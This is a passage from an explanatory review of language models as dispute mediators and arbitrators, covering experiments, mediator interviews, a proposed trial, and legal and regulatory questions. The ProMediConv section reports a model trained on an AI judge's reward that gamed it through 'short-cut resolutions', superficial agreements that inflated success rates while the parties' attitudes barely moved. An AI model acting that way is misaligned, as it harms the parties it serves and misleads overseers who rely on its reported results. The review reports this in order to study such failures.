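Hale and Gratch tested mediation during an argument by having 164 people play the seller in the jersey dispute against GPT-4o, which played the buyer. Some sellers had no mediator, some had an untrained human recruited online, and some had an AI mediator. In the AI condition, a small version of GPT-5 rated the need to intervene from one to ten after each message, and the full GPT-5 wrote an intervention if the rating was above seven. After eight messages, either side could propose a final deal or walk out. Sellers lost their whole bonus if either side walked out.

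| | AI mediator | No mediator | Human mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 55 | 59 | 50 |
| Ended in a walk-out | 47.3% | 54.2% | 58.0% |
| Mediator's messages per dispute | 7.1 | – | 6.2 |

The differences in walk-outs could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53), but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. If an AI mediator really reduced walk-outs from 54 to 47 per cent, a study would need about 800 disputes in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the reduction.

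The AI mediator had a clearer effect on emotions. GPT-4.1 rated the emotions in each seller's messages on a scale from 0 to 1. The average rating for negative emotions fell from 0.24 before the AI mediator's messages to 0.18 after them. It did not change significantly after the human mediators' messages. People may calm down after an outburst anyway, so Hale and Gratch also marked where the AI would have intervened in disputes that had no mediator, and found no significant drop at those points.

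These ratings are rough. When human readers rated a sample of the same messages, their scores correlated with GPT-4.1's at 0.58 for anger, but at only 0.10 for sadness and 0.03 for fear, the other two emotions in the negative score. Positive emotions rose from 0.09 to 0.14 after the AI's messages, but the change did not differ significantly between the three groups.

Hale and Gratch also asked whether the AI helped the two sides find trades. They measured the room for trades, or integrative potential, by how differently the two sides divided their 100 points:

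IP = 1 − (b · s) / (‖b‖ ‖s‖)

Here b and s are the buyer's and seller's lists of weights, and the fraction is their cosine similarity. The average seller in the jersey example has an IP of only about 0.08, because both sides put the most weight on the refund. A seller who put 70 points on the buyer's review and 10 on each of the other issues would have an IP of about 0.59. The measure misses gains from issues on which the parties don't conflict. If both cared only about receiving an apology, IP would be zero, although mutual apologies would give both everything they wanted.

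The AI mediator's advantage over the human mediators, measured by the two sides' total score, grew as IP rose. This interaction was only marginally significant (p = 0.056). It was significant for the seller's score (p = 0.04) but not for the buyer's (p = 0.16). A walk-out counted as zero points for both sides, so a higher total could reflect better deals, more deals or both.

Any advantage for the AI could plausibly come from suggesting trade-offs more often. It did so at 38 per cent of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7 per cent for the human mediators. One human mediator told the parties that both would "have to make some compromises", without naming any. But both kinds of mediator could see the weights that the parties had entered. The experiment therefore tested whether a mediator could use known preferences, not whether it could discover them, which is harder.

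Even the stated weights were not very stable. Sellers entered them again after the dispute, and the average rank correlation between the two sets was 0.58. For a seller ranking four issues, swapping the first with the second and the third with the fourth gives a correlation of 0.6. Some sellers may have changed their minds during the argument, and others may have filled in the form carelessly. Either way, a model that predicted the first set of weights perfectly would still be a poor guide to what those sellers said they wanted at the end.

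The AI buyer further limits the results. About half of these disputes ended in a walk-out, compared with about 18 per cent of the original *KODIS* disputes between two people. Hale and Gratch used a model as the buyer to create situations that needed a mediator. The model may have been more provocative, or more stubborn, than a typical human buyer.

### Earlier comparisons with untrained people

Before researchers let models mediate live disputes, they compared individual messages written by models and by people. For *Robots in the Middle* (2024), Tan, Westermann and colleagues wrote 50 imaginary disputes of four messages each. For each dispute, GPT-4o and members of the research team each chose a type of intervention, such as encouraging the parties to exchange information, and wrote a message to them. Blind evaluators rated the model's choice of intervention as good as or better than the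 human one in 62 per cent of cases, and its message in 84 per cent.

None of the people who wrote or judged the messages had trained as mediators, and none was a native English speaker, so GPT-4o's fluent English may have given it an advantage. The evaluators also marked people down for proposing very specific solutions or saying who was at fault. A compromise plan has to be specific, so a high score in this test does not show that a model would write a good one.

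*AI-Mediated Dispute Resolution* (Hale, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used recorded *KODIS* disputes and found that a GPT model intervened more often in disputes that were frustrating or ended in a walk-out. An extended version, *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (2026), had 106 participants compare the model's interventions with those of untrained humans. The participants preferred the model's by 71 to 35, but the disputes were already over, so the interventions could not affect the outcome.

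The same paper includes 98 new disputes in which two people argued while a third mediated. Afterwards, the researchers had GPT-4o mark where it would have spoken. In the half of disputes where the mediator's timing was closer to the model's, 11 per cent ended in a walk-out, compared with 29 per cent in the other half. The gap may not reflect the model's judgment, because the measure also gives a perfect score when both stay silent, as they might in an easy dispute that would have ended well anyway. A second measure, which compared the reasons for intervening and left out disputes in which the mediator said nothing, also linked agreement with the model to fewer walk-outs. This makes the finding harder to dismiss, though GPT-4o never spoke to the people in these disputes.

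Studies in this area often compare language models with amateur mediators, which is a weak comparison, and the Habermas Machine's developers did the same. Bergen and Kraus used professionals, but only for the private conversations before mediation begins.

### Mediation between simulated parties

Simulations let researchers run far more mediations than they could with people. Chen and colleagues used their 330 Chinese cases to generate over 14,000 mediations in which language models played every participant. A mediation counted as a success if every simulated party accepted the final plan. With no special instructions, 82 per cent succeeded. The researchers then told one or all of the parties to follow a particular style.

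| Instructed style | One party follows it | All parties follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise | 95% | 99% |
| Collaborate | 93% | 99% |
| Put the other side first | 88% | 97% |
| Avoid conflict | 54% | 37% |
| Compete | 29% | 11% |

Chen and colleagues point out that these patterns fit theories from social science, such as group polarisation, the tendency of like-minded groups to become more extreme. But the models may simply have been following instructions, since a party told to compete will refuse more plans, and their training data probably included these theories. The table is more useful as a warning to anyone who tests a mediation system on simulated people, because changing one line in a prompt can move the success rate from 99 to 11 per cent.

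The simulated parties may also be too polite. When legal experts compared 20 of the simulations with human-written versions, they preferred the simulated parties' communication in ten cases and the human-written parties' in one. A mediator who does well with courteous parties may not cope with real ones, who interrupt, sulk and insult each other. The comparison does not show how realistic the simulations were, because the human versions were themselves reconstructions, not transcripts.

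A language model also judged how satisfied the parties were. Its ratings agreed only weakly with those of legal experts (Cohen's kappa of 0.36, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The experts agreed with one another no better, at 0.34. If experts can't tell from a transcript whether a party is satisfied, researchers running a trial have to ask the parties themselves.

In *ProMediConv*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) started with 972 cases from Chinese books on mediation and used software to turn them into dialogues with an average of 3.5 parties each. They then tested models as mediators between simulated parties, with a limit of 20 turns. Small or older general-purpose models succeeded in 68 to 86 per cent of cases, and two models specialised in law succeeded in 54 to 66 per cent. A small model they trained on the dialogues succeeded in 91 per cent.

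The last step of that training shows why a success rate can mislead. The researchers rewarded the model when another language model judged that a mediation was going well, and its success rate rose from 77 to 91 per cent. But the average change in each party's attitude, measured on a four-stage scale, barely increased, from 0.97 to 0.99 stages. Wei and colleagues describe some of the agreements as "short-cut resolutions", in which the mediator ends the conversation with a superficial agreement before dealing with everyone's claims. As the number of parties grew, attitudes moved less and mediations took longer, but the success rate stayed about the same.

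Some techniques that Wei and colleagues took from Chinese practice manuals would also worry a designer of compromise plans. One is "strategic ambiguity", as when a mediator tells a young couple not to dwell on who was right. Another is to bring in a party's friends to help persuade that party. Either may get people who have to live together to agree, but vagueness can leave the terms unclear, and pressure from friends can weaken consent.

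Designers can use simulated parties to find bugs in a system, such as leaking one side's secrets, favouring whoever speaks first or getting stuck when someone refuses every plan. But simulated parties have no money or reputation to lose by accepting a plan, and they can't show whether a real person will later pay what she promised.

### What working mediators report

Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026), in *MedAIting with the Mediators*, interviewed 21 professional mediators with an average of nearly 14 years of experience, 16 in the United States and five in the United Arab Emirates. Sixteen were interested in an AI co-mediator that would support a session without taking it over, and eight wanted help drafting agreements. One said a draft could take her seven hours, for instance when a couple would keep owning a house together and decide years later whether to sell it.

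Opinions differed about whether AI should propose terms. One divorce mediator thought AI could tell people that their chances in court were worse than they believed, which she felt her own role did not allow. Another described a case in which an AI suggested a settlement figure that became an anchor, a number that pulls later offers towards it, and progress stalled. This case supports the rule that mediators should save a complete proposal for the end, and it also supports showing the parties several terms at once instead of a single sum.

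The mediators also described changes that a model working from an early interview would miss. One said people start out fixed in their positions but begin to shift if the mediation is going well. Garcia Ayala and colleagues warn that an AI that treats the first answers as final could preserve the positions mediation is meant to change. This is consistent with the unstable weights in the jersey experiment.

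A calm conversation can also hide coercion. One mediator thought a 30-minute session had gone well until the husband wrote to say that his wife was verbally abusive and they could not continue together. A model that read only the transcript would have had even less chance of noticing the abuse. But automatically rejecting such cases could also do harm. A divorce mediator described clients who knowingly gave up money they might have won in court because they wanted to leave an abusive marriage quickly. Such a plan would look unfair to the client by the usual scoring, but the client might have good reasons to accept it.

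Several mediators did not see a signed agreement as the main goal. In some workplace disputes, success meant that two colleagues could talk to each other again, even without a written agreement. Garcia Ayala and colleagues add that a company paid for each agreement would have a reason to build a system that closes cases quickly. The three AI assistants they designed after the interviews were thought experiments, so the study provides evidence about what mediators need but does not test whether software can provide it.

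### A trial on real disputes

None of these experiments took people with a real claim against each other and gave them a plan chosen by a rule that guarantees representation or a veto. Mediation is usually confidential, so courts and online dispute services may hold relevant unpublished results. Accounts from practice, such as lawyers' complaints in Law360 about clients who consult chatbots, describe how people use AI but don't measure whether a mediation system works.

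A small claims court or an online marketplace would be a good place for a first trial, because many disputes there are similar and the stakes are modest. A trained person would first exclude cases that need a public ruling or show signs of coercion. Both parties would have to agree to take part, and either could still go to court afterwards. The researchers would then randomly assign each dispute to one of three arms.

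| Arm | Private interviews | Written plans | Choice of the final plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional mediation | Trained mediator | Mediator and parties | The parties negotiate |
| Model's choice | Language model | Eleven drafts by the model | The model picks one |
| Parties' veto | Same model, same questions | Eleven drafts from the same prompt | The parties remove drafts in turn |

In the veto arm, each party would first delete any draft it liked less than going to court. The parties would then take turns vetoing drafts, as in the bar example, with a coin toss deciding who starts. If all eleven drafts survived the first step, each party would remove five, so an honest party could not end up with any of its five least favourite plans. In both AI arms, the parties would then accept or decline the final plan in confidence.

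Comparing the first two arms would show how a model compares with a professional. Comparing the last two would show whether the veto improves on the model's own choice, because both would use the same interviews and drafting method. Before the parties deleted any drafts, the model would also predict which ones each party would delete. This would test the discriminative query on real settlement plans without a fourth arm. Asking some parties to repeat a few choices a day later would show how consistent people are, which limits how accurate any prediction could be.

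The main outcome should be the share of all assigned disputes in which both sides carry out the agreed plan. Measuring acceptance alone could favour the less effective arm. Suppose that 80 of 100 pairs accept the model's plan and 60 per cent of those keep to it, while 60 of 100 pairs settle with a professional and 90 per cent of those keep to the settlement. The professional's arm would then have 54 completed plans and the model's 48, despite the model's higher acceptance rate.

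The researchers should also record the time and cost of each dispute, and each party's satisfaction, including the lower of the two scores. Lawyers who don't know which arm produced a plan could check it for illegal or missing terms. The researchers should report results separately for people with and without a lawyer, and for businesses that use the service often. If a seller's results improve with every case, the seller may be learning to manipulate the system.

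To track compliance, the researchers would list every duty in a plan with its deadline, then check each one 30 days after that deadline. Payment records and the website's logs are better evidence than the parties' memories. At six months and a year, the researchers would ask both parties whether they still accept the outcome and search court records for new claims. They should also follow the disputes that went to court, since people don't always obey judgments either.

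If half of the disputes in one arm end in a completed plan, an experiment would need about 390 disputes per arm to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 60 per cent in another arm, and about 1,600 per arm to have the same chance of detecting a rise to 55 per cent. The veto may well make only a small difference in disputes between two parties, so a marketplace with thousands of complaints would be a better place to test it than a single court.

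Two-party disputes can't test whether a rule protects minorities. Testing this would require a second trial with groups, such as tenants who disagree about what to ask of their landlord. Each group would receive one set of drafts, and the researchers would randomly assign the group either the Schulze method or the proportional veto. They would then compare the two rules on how satisfied the least satisfied members were, and on how many members of the smallest faction signed the plan and were still keeping to it a year later.

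## Turning a proposed plan into a binding outcome

A plan chosen by a fair rule becomes legally binding only when someone turns it into a contract, an arbitration award or a court order. Until then, if the seller in the jersey dispute ignores P3, the buyer has nothing to enforce. These three routes differ mainly in when the parties lose the right to refuse the plan.

### Four kinds of authority

| Form | Who consents, and when | If someone refuses | What a party can challenge | Who answers for mistakes |
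|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft for a human mediator | Nobody, until the parties sign something | Talks go on | Nothing yet | The mediator, who should catch them |
| Mediator's proposal | Both parties, in private, after reading the terms | Everyone hears only that there is no deal | The contract, for instance for fraud or duress | Mostly the parties who accepted |
| Consent award or court order | Both parties, after reading the terms, and then the arbitrator or judge who records them | The case continues | Very little, because both agreed | Mostly the parties, though the arbitrator or judge can decline to record bad terms |
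| Plan imposed by an arbitrator | Both parties, before any plan exists | The plan binds them anyway | The procedure and the arbitrator's powers, rarely the merits | The arbitrator, who usually owes no damages |

These are typical arrangements, and the details vary between countries.

The safest way to use an unproven model is to give its draft to a human mediator, because a trained person then reads every clause before the parties do. But this weakens any guarantee the selection rule provides. If the mediator replaces a clause, the parties no longer have the plan that survived the vetoes or had the largest product of gains, so someone has to run the rule again.

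When both sides accept a mediator's proposal, they have a contract. If the seller breaks it, the buyer still has to sue, although the court only has to decide what the seller promised. A consent award makes that lawsuit unnecessary. Under the UNCITRAL Model Law, the United Nations template for national arbitration statutes, parties who settle during an arbitration can ask the tribunal to record their terms as an award, which has the same status as any other award. The tribunal may object, which gives it a chance to stop an unlawful term, such as payment for removing a truthful review.

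In *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland* (1986), the US Supreme Court held that a consent decree, which records a settlement as a court order, may provide broader relief than the court could have awarded after a trial. A court with suitable powers could therefore record a plan that includes apologies, even if it would have ruled only on the refund.

An arbitrator who imposes a plan needs more authority than an ordinary arbitration clause provides. Arbitrators normally apply the law, and the Model Law lets them decide by what they consider fair only if the parties have expressly authorised it. The parties should therefore name the rule the arbitrator will use in their agreement and set limits, such as that no plan may give either side less than the expected verdict.

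Courts rarely correct an arbitrator's legal mistakes, as a 2026 case from Quebec illustrates. An arbitrator had dismissed a claim of about C$1.2 million because the claimant, a provider of accommodation for adults, gave notice after a 90-day deadline. As Gowling WLG reports in *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration*, the court considered that getting the law wrong would not by itself justify annulling the award, even if the legal rule concerned public policy.

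The court annulled the award anyway, because the arbitrator had relied on cases and legal writings that AI had invented. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, the court reasoned that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to that person's own decision, and that this arbitrator had in effect delegated it. The parties had 60 days to choose a new arbitrator. The judgment doesn't ban AI, and Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that an award may stand if AI played only a minor part. The case did not involve parties who had asked in advance for a computed plan. An award based on such a plan would be easier to defend against the charge of delegation, but an arbitrator who signed the plan without checking it would still be taking a risk.

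### What follows a refusal

If the seller is abroad and suing is unrealistic, the buyer is no better off than someone with a hopeless claim. The Nash solution, which is P3 at even odds in court, then becomes P7. P7 gives the buyer 28.5 points less than P3 and the seller 19.5 more, although neither party's preferences have changed.

The right to sue doesn't help the buyer much if the seller expects them not to use it. With even odds at trial, P3 remains the Nash solution only if there is at least about a one-in-three chance that the buyer will file. The seller has the money and no reason to hurry. Fiss's objection about unequal wealth applies too, since the party with enough money to wait has the better fallback. A private site such as Mediator.ai can't issue a ruling when a party declines.

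The European Union's platform for online shoppers shows what can happen when a business can ignore a complaint. It passed a complaint to a dispute resolution body only if the trader agreed. When the European Commission proposed closing the platform in 2023, it reported that traders had responded positively to only 2 per cent of complaints, about 200 cases a year. The platform closed in July 2025, and that December the European Parliament and Council (2025) amended the rules on consumer disputes to reflect the closure.

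By contrast, eBay's resolution centre handled about 60 million disputes a year at its peak, according to *(A)I rest my case* (Duncan, Leroni and Mahomed, 2026). A marketplace that can refund a buyer or suspend a seller could offer the parties a generated plan and impose its own decision if they refused, provided they knew beforehand how it would decide.

### Mediation or arbitration by another name

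Many mediators would object that a system that works out and proposes the fair outcome is arbitrating. The Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators, which three American professional bodies adopted in 2005, make party self-determination the basic principle of mediation. They define it as a voluntary, uncoerced decision in which each party makes free and informed choices about the process and the outcome. In 1996, the law professors Kimberlee Kovach and Lela Love called "evaluative" mediation an oxymoron. They argued that parties who expect the mediator to assess the case will try to win the mediator over instead of working on the problem together. People who know a model is scoring their answers are tempted to do the same.

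The usual reply is that nobody has to accept a proposal. Leonard Riskin, who classified mediators' styles in the 1990s, treated evaluation as something many mediators already do. A party who has no idea what a court would decide can hardly make an informed choice. A compromise plan is also based on the parties' priorities rather than the mediator's opinion of who deserves to win.

This reply works for P3 if the buyer and seller understand it and can still go to court. It is weaker for a tenant without a lawyer who is told that a computer has found the fair answer, and weaker still if refusal carries a penalty. US federal courts already penalize the refusal of some settlement offers. Under Rule 68, a claimant who rejects a defendant's formal offer and then wins no more than it offered must pay the costs incurred after the offer. A similar penalty for rejecting a generated plan would leave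 the parties formally free to refuse but make refusal expensive.

Calling a plan "fair" is part of the problem, because different rules can pick different plans for the same dispute and no single plan is the fair one. A mediator could let the parties choose the rule before they see any plans, then describe P3 as the plan with the largest product of the two sides' gains and explain what that means. The parties' self-determination would then include choosing the rule as well as accepting or rejecting the plan.

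Changing from mediator to decision-maker partway through a dispute is harder to defend. If a tenant tells a mediating system that she would accept half of what she claims, and the same system later imposes a plan, the plan may give her only half because of what she said. Tenants who foresee this will say less. The Model Standards forbid a mediator to take on another dispute-resolution role in the same matter without the parties' consent, and software should meet at least that standard. The system that imposes a plan should not have access to the earlier private interviews unless both sides agree.

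### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association launched its AI arbitrator on 3 November 2025, as it announced in *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The service covers construction disputes between two parties, without live witnesses. Under the association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in their February 2026 version, a case goes as follows:

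1. Both parties agree that the AI will make "a preliminary decision", which a human arbitrator will review. The claimant pays $2,500.
2. They file their arguments and evidence, and correct the AI's summaries.
3. The AI selects the human arbitrator from the association's list. If a party objects, the association replaces that person.
4. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons. The human arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites it, and signs.

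If the respondent refuses in step 1, the claimant gets the fee back. If the parties' contract already requires arbitration with the association, the case moves to the association's ordinary procedure, so a refusal leads to another ruling. Without such a contract, no case begins unless both sides sign an agreement.

The draft may cover damages, legal fees and costs, and claimants may ask for other kinds of relief. The AI and the arbitrator consider only the positions, arguments and evidence that the parties submit. The service makes rulings faster and cheaper, but it doesn't produce compromise plans, because the rules don't provide for asking either side how it would rank possible settlements.

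After the award, the parties have ten business days to request corrections of clerical, typographical or calculation errors. The arbitrator can't reopen the decision, and the winner can ask a court to enter judgment on the award. *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* makes the human arbitrator responsible for correcting any deficiencies before signing. But the parties also agree that neither the AAA nor the arbitrator is liable for anything they do or fail to do in the case, so neither has to compensate a party for a mistake the arbitrator misses.

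Quinn Emanuel (2026) reported that, as of March 2026, the service had not issued its first award, partly because both sides must agree to use it. On its *AI Arbitrator* page, the association cites "early results" of 20 to 25 per cent faster resolution and savings of 35 per cent or more. It published the same figures in October 2025, before the launch, so they must have come from testing.

Two of the rules would suit a process that proposes compromises. The parties can pause a case for 30 days, or longer if they agree, to try mediation. They can also choose at the start to receive only an advisory award, which neither may cite in later proceedings. An advisory award would give both sides the same forecast of the verdict, which a mediator could use as the disagreement point. The American Arbitration Association also offers a Resolution Simulator that models a decision for one party alone. If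 opponents each ran it on their own documents, their forecasts could end up further apart than before.

Arbitrus.ai, a more radical private service, would automate the whole arbitration for a flat $10,000. Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), in *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, tested it on 100 hypothetical cases and reported that it invented no material but cited two sources that didn't support the text. Gandall and McLaren run the company that sells it. They rely on the Federal Arbitration Act, which makes most agreements to arbitrate enforceable, but hypothetical cases can't show whether courts would enforce an award made without a human.

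It is unclear whether any court or government lets a language model propose settlements in live disputes, but some public bodies already have procedures that could include such a proposal. At British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online tribunal for small claims and some other disputes, human staff help the parties negotiate and can turn an agreement into an enforceable order. If the parties don't agree, a tribunal member decides. The parties could receive a generated plan just before that last step, knowing that a member would decide the dispute if they rejected it.

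### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. High-risk systems are legal but must meet requirements such as risk management, technical documentation and human oversight. These include AI that helps a court research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. They also include AI used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution, when the outcome has legal effects for the parties.

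The European Commission published draft guidelines on these categories in May 2026. Wolters Kluwer's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that arbitration will usually count as high-risk under the draft because an award binds the parties. Mediation typically will not, because its outcome doesn't bind anyone by itself. Tools that parties and their lawyers use for their own submissions are also outside the category. The article criticises the draft for including arbitration institutions among the bodies it covers, because tribunals, not institutions, decide cases.

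These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, gives the same date in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

On this reading, the high-risk rules would probably cover a model that drafts an imposed plan, but usually not one that drafts for a mediator or writes a mediator's proposal. Consent awards are less clear, because the award binds the parties but the tribunal only records what they agreed. The task also matters, since forecasting the verdict involves applying the law and choosing the plan with the largest product of gains does not.

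A provider of binding plans could not avoid the rules by putting that forecast in a separate program. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat linked components as one system when their joint output materially influences a decision. Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category either.

### What a plan gives away

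Parties tell a mediator things in private that they would not tell each other, such as a deadline or the lowest sum they would accept. Kim warns in *What privacy leads must ask before allowing generative AI* (2026) that when companies put settlement proposals into unvetted AI tools, outsiders may retain the proposals and the companies may accidentally lose legal privilege, which protects communications with their lawyers.

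The settlement amount can reveal a party's confidential bid even if the software never discloses it. Suppose a program compares two confidential bids, as Smartsettle ONE does, and both parties know that it always settles at the midpoint. A defendant who offered $60,000 and pays $55,000 can then work out that the claimant bid $50,000.

The information that complete plans reveal is less exact, but it can still be valuable. If the mediator proposes only plans that both sides score above going to court, the buyer learns from P3 that the seller would rather refund the full price, in exchange for an apology and the removal of the bad review, than take an even chance in court. The buyer still learns this if their refusal is kept secret, because they have already read the terms. Each revised proposal would reveal a little more about both sides, which is another reason to make only one.

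The data that the provider keeps is a separate risk. According to its terms of use in *Digital Dispute Resolution Center* (2025), the American Arbitration Association keeps case data in a closed environment and does not use it to train the underlying foundation models. It may use de-identified and aggregated data to train its own version of the system, and outside companies may process submissions. Users also grant a perpetual licence to use their submissions, including for improving the platform. The box they tick at the end lists submissions, as well as de-identified data, among the material that may help improve "the AI it relies upon".

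Such terms may be acceptable for invoices and building plans. A private interview about someone's lowest acceptable offer needs stricter terms, especially if the provider will handle later disputes involving the same business. The parties should agree in advance who can read the interviews, whether outside companies will process them, and when the provider must delete them. If the provider deleted them immediately, no one could check the result, so a neutral could hold the records until the deadline for challenging the plan has passed.

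### Reasons that the losing party can check

The reasons for P3 have to show that the mediator applied the agreed rule to the scores the parties actually gave. A judge's reasons explain why one side was right, but P3 involves no such finding.

The American Arbitration Association's procedure would not be enough for this. The parties correct the summaries, but they never see the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft award. In the Quebec case, the court held that a decision's legitimacy rests on the decision-maker's own reasoning, not on a rationalisation from outside. A language model could easily write a persuasive page about why P3 is fair that has nothing to do with why the formula selected it. The calculation is the real reason, and each party should receive:

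- the rule, as the parties agreed it before anyone drafted a plan
- every draft, including any that the mediator deleted, with the reason for deleting it
- the party's own weights and its own score for each draft, with a chance to correct them before the choice
- the forecast of the verdict, with legal sources that a person has looked up
- a statement from a neutral who has checked the other side's figures

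The neutral doesn't have to disclose those figures. Suppose the buyer asks why P3 won, when P4 would have raised the buyer's gain over court from 27.5 to 43.5 points. Under the Nash rule, P3 beats P4 if the seller's gain under P4 is less than 27.5/43.5, or about 63 per cent, of the seller's gain under P3. The neutral can confirm that it is below that threshold, which tells the buyer something new about the seller but doesn't reveal the true figure of 37 per cent or the seller's weights.

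Taking turns to veto drafts is easier to check, because each party can see that every draft it vetoed stayed out. With only two parties, however, the full list also shows what the other side vetoed.

Being able to check the drafts and scores matters most when an arbitrator imposes the plan. A court that won't correct an arbitrator's error of law may still intervene if the arbitrator seriously departs from the procedure the parties agreed on. If their contract calls for the plan with the largest product of gains and the arbitrator picks another, the losing party can argue that this is such a departure and use the scores as evidence.
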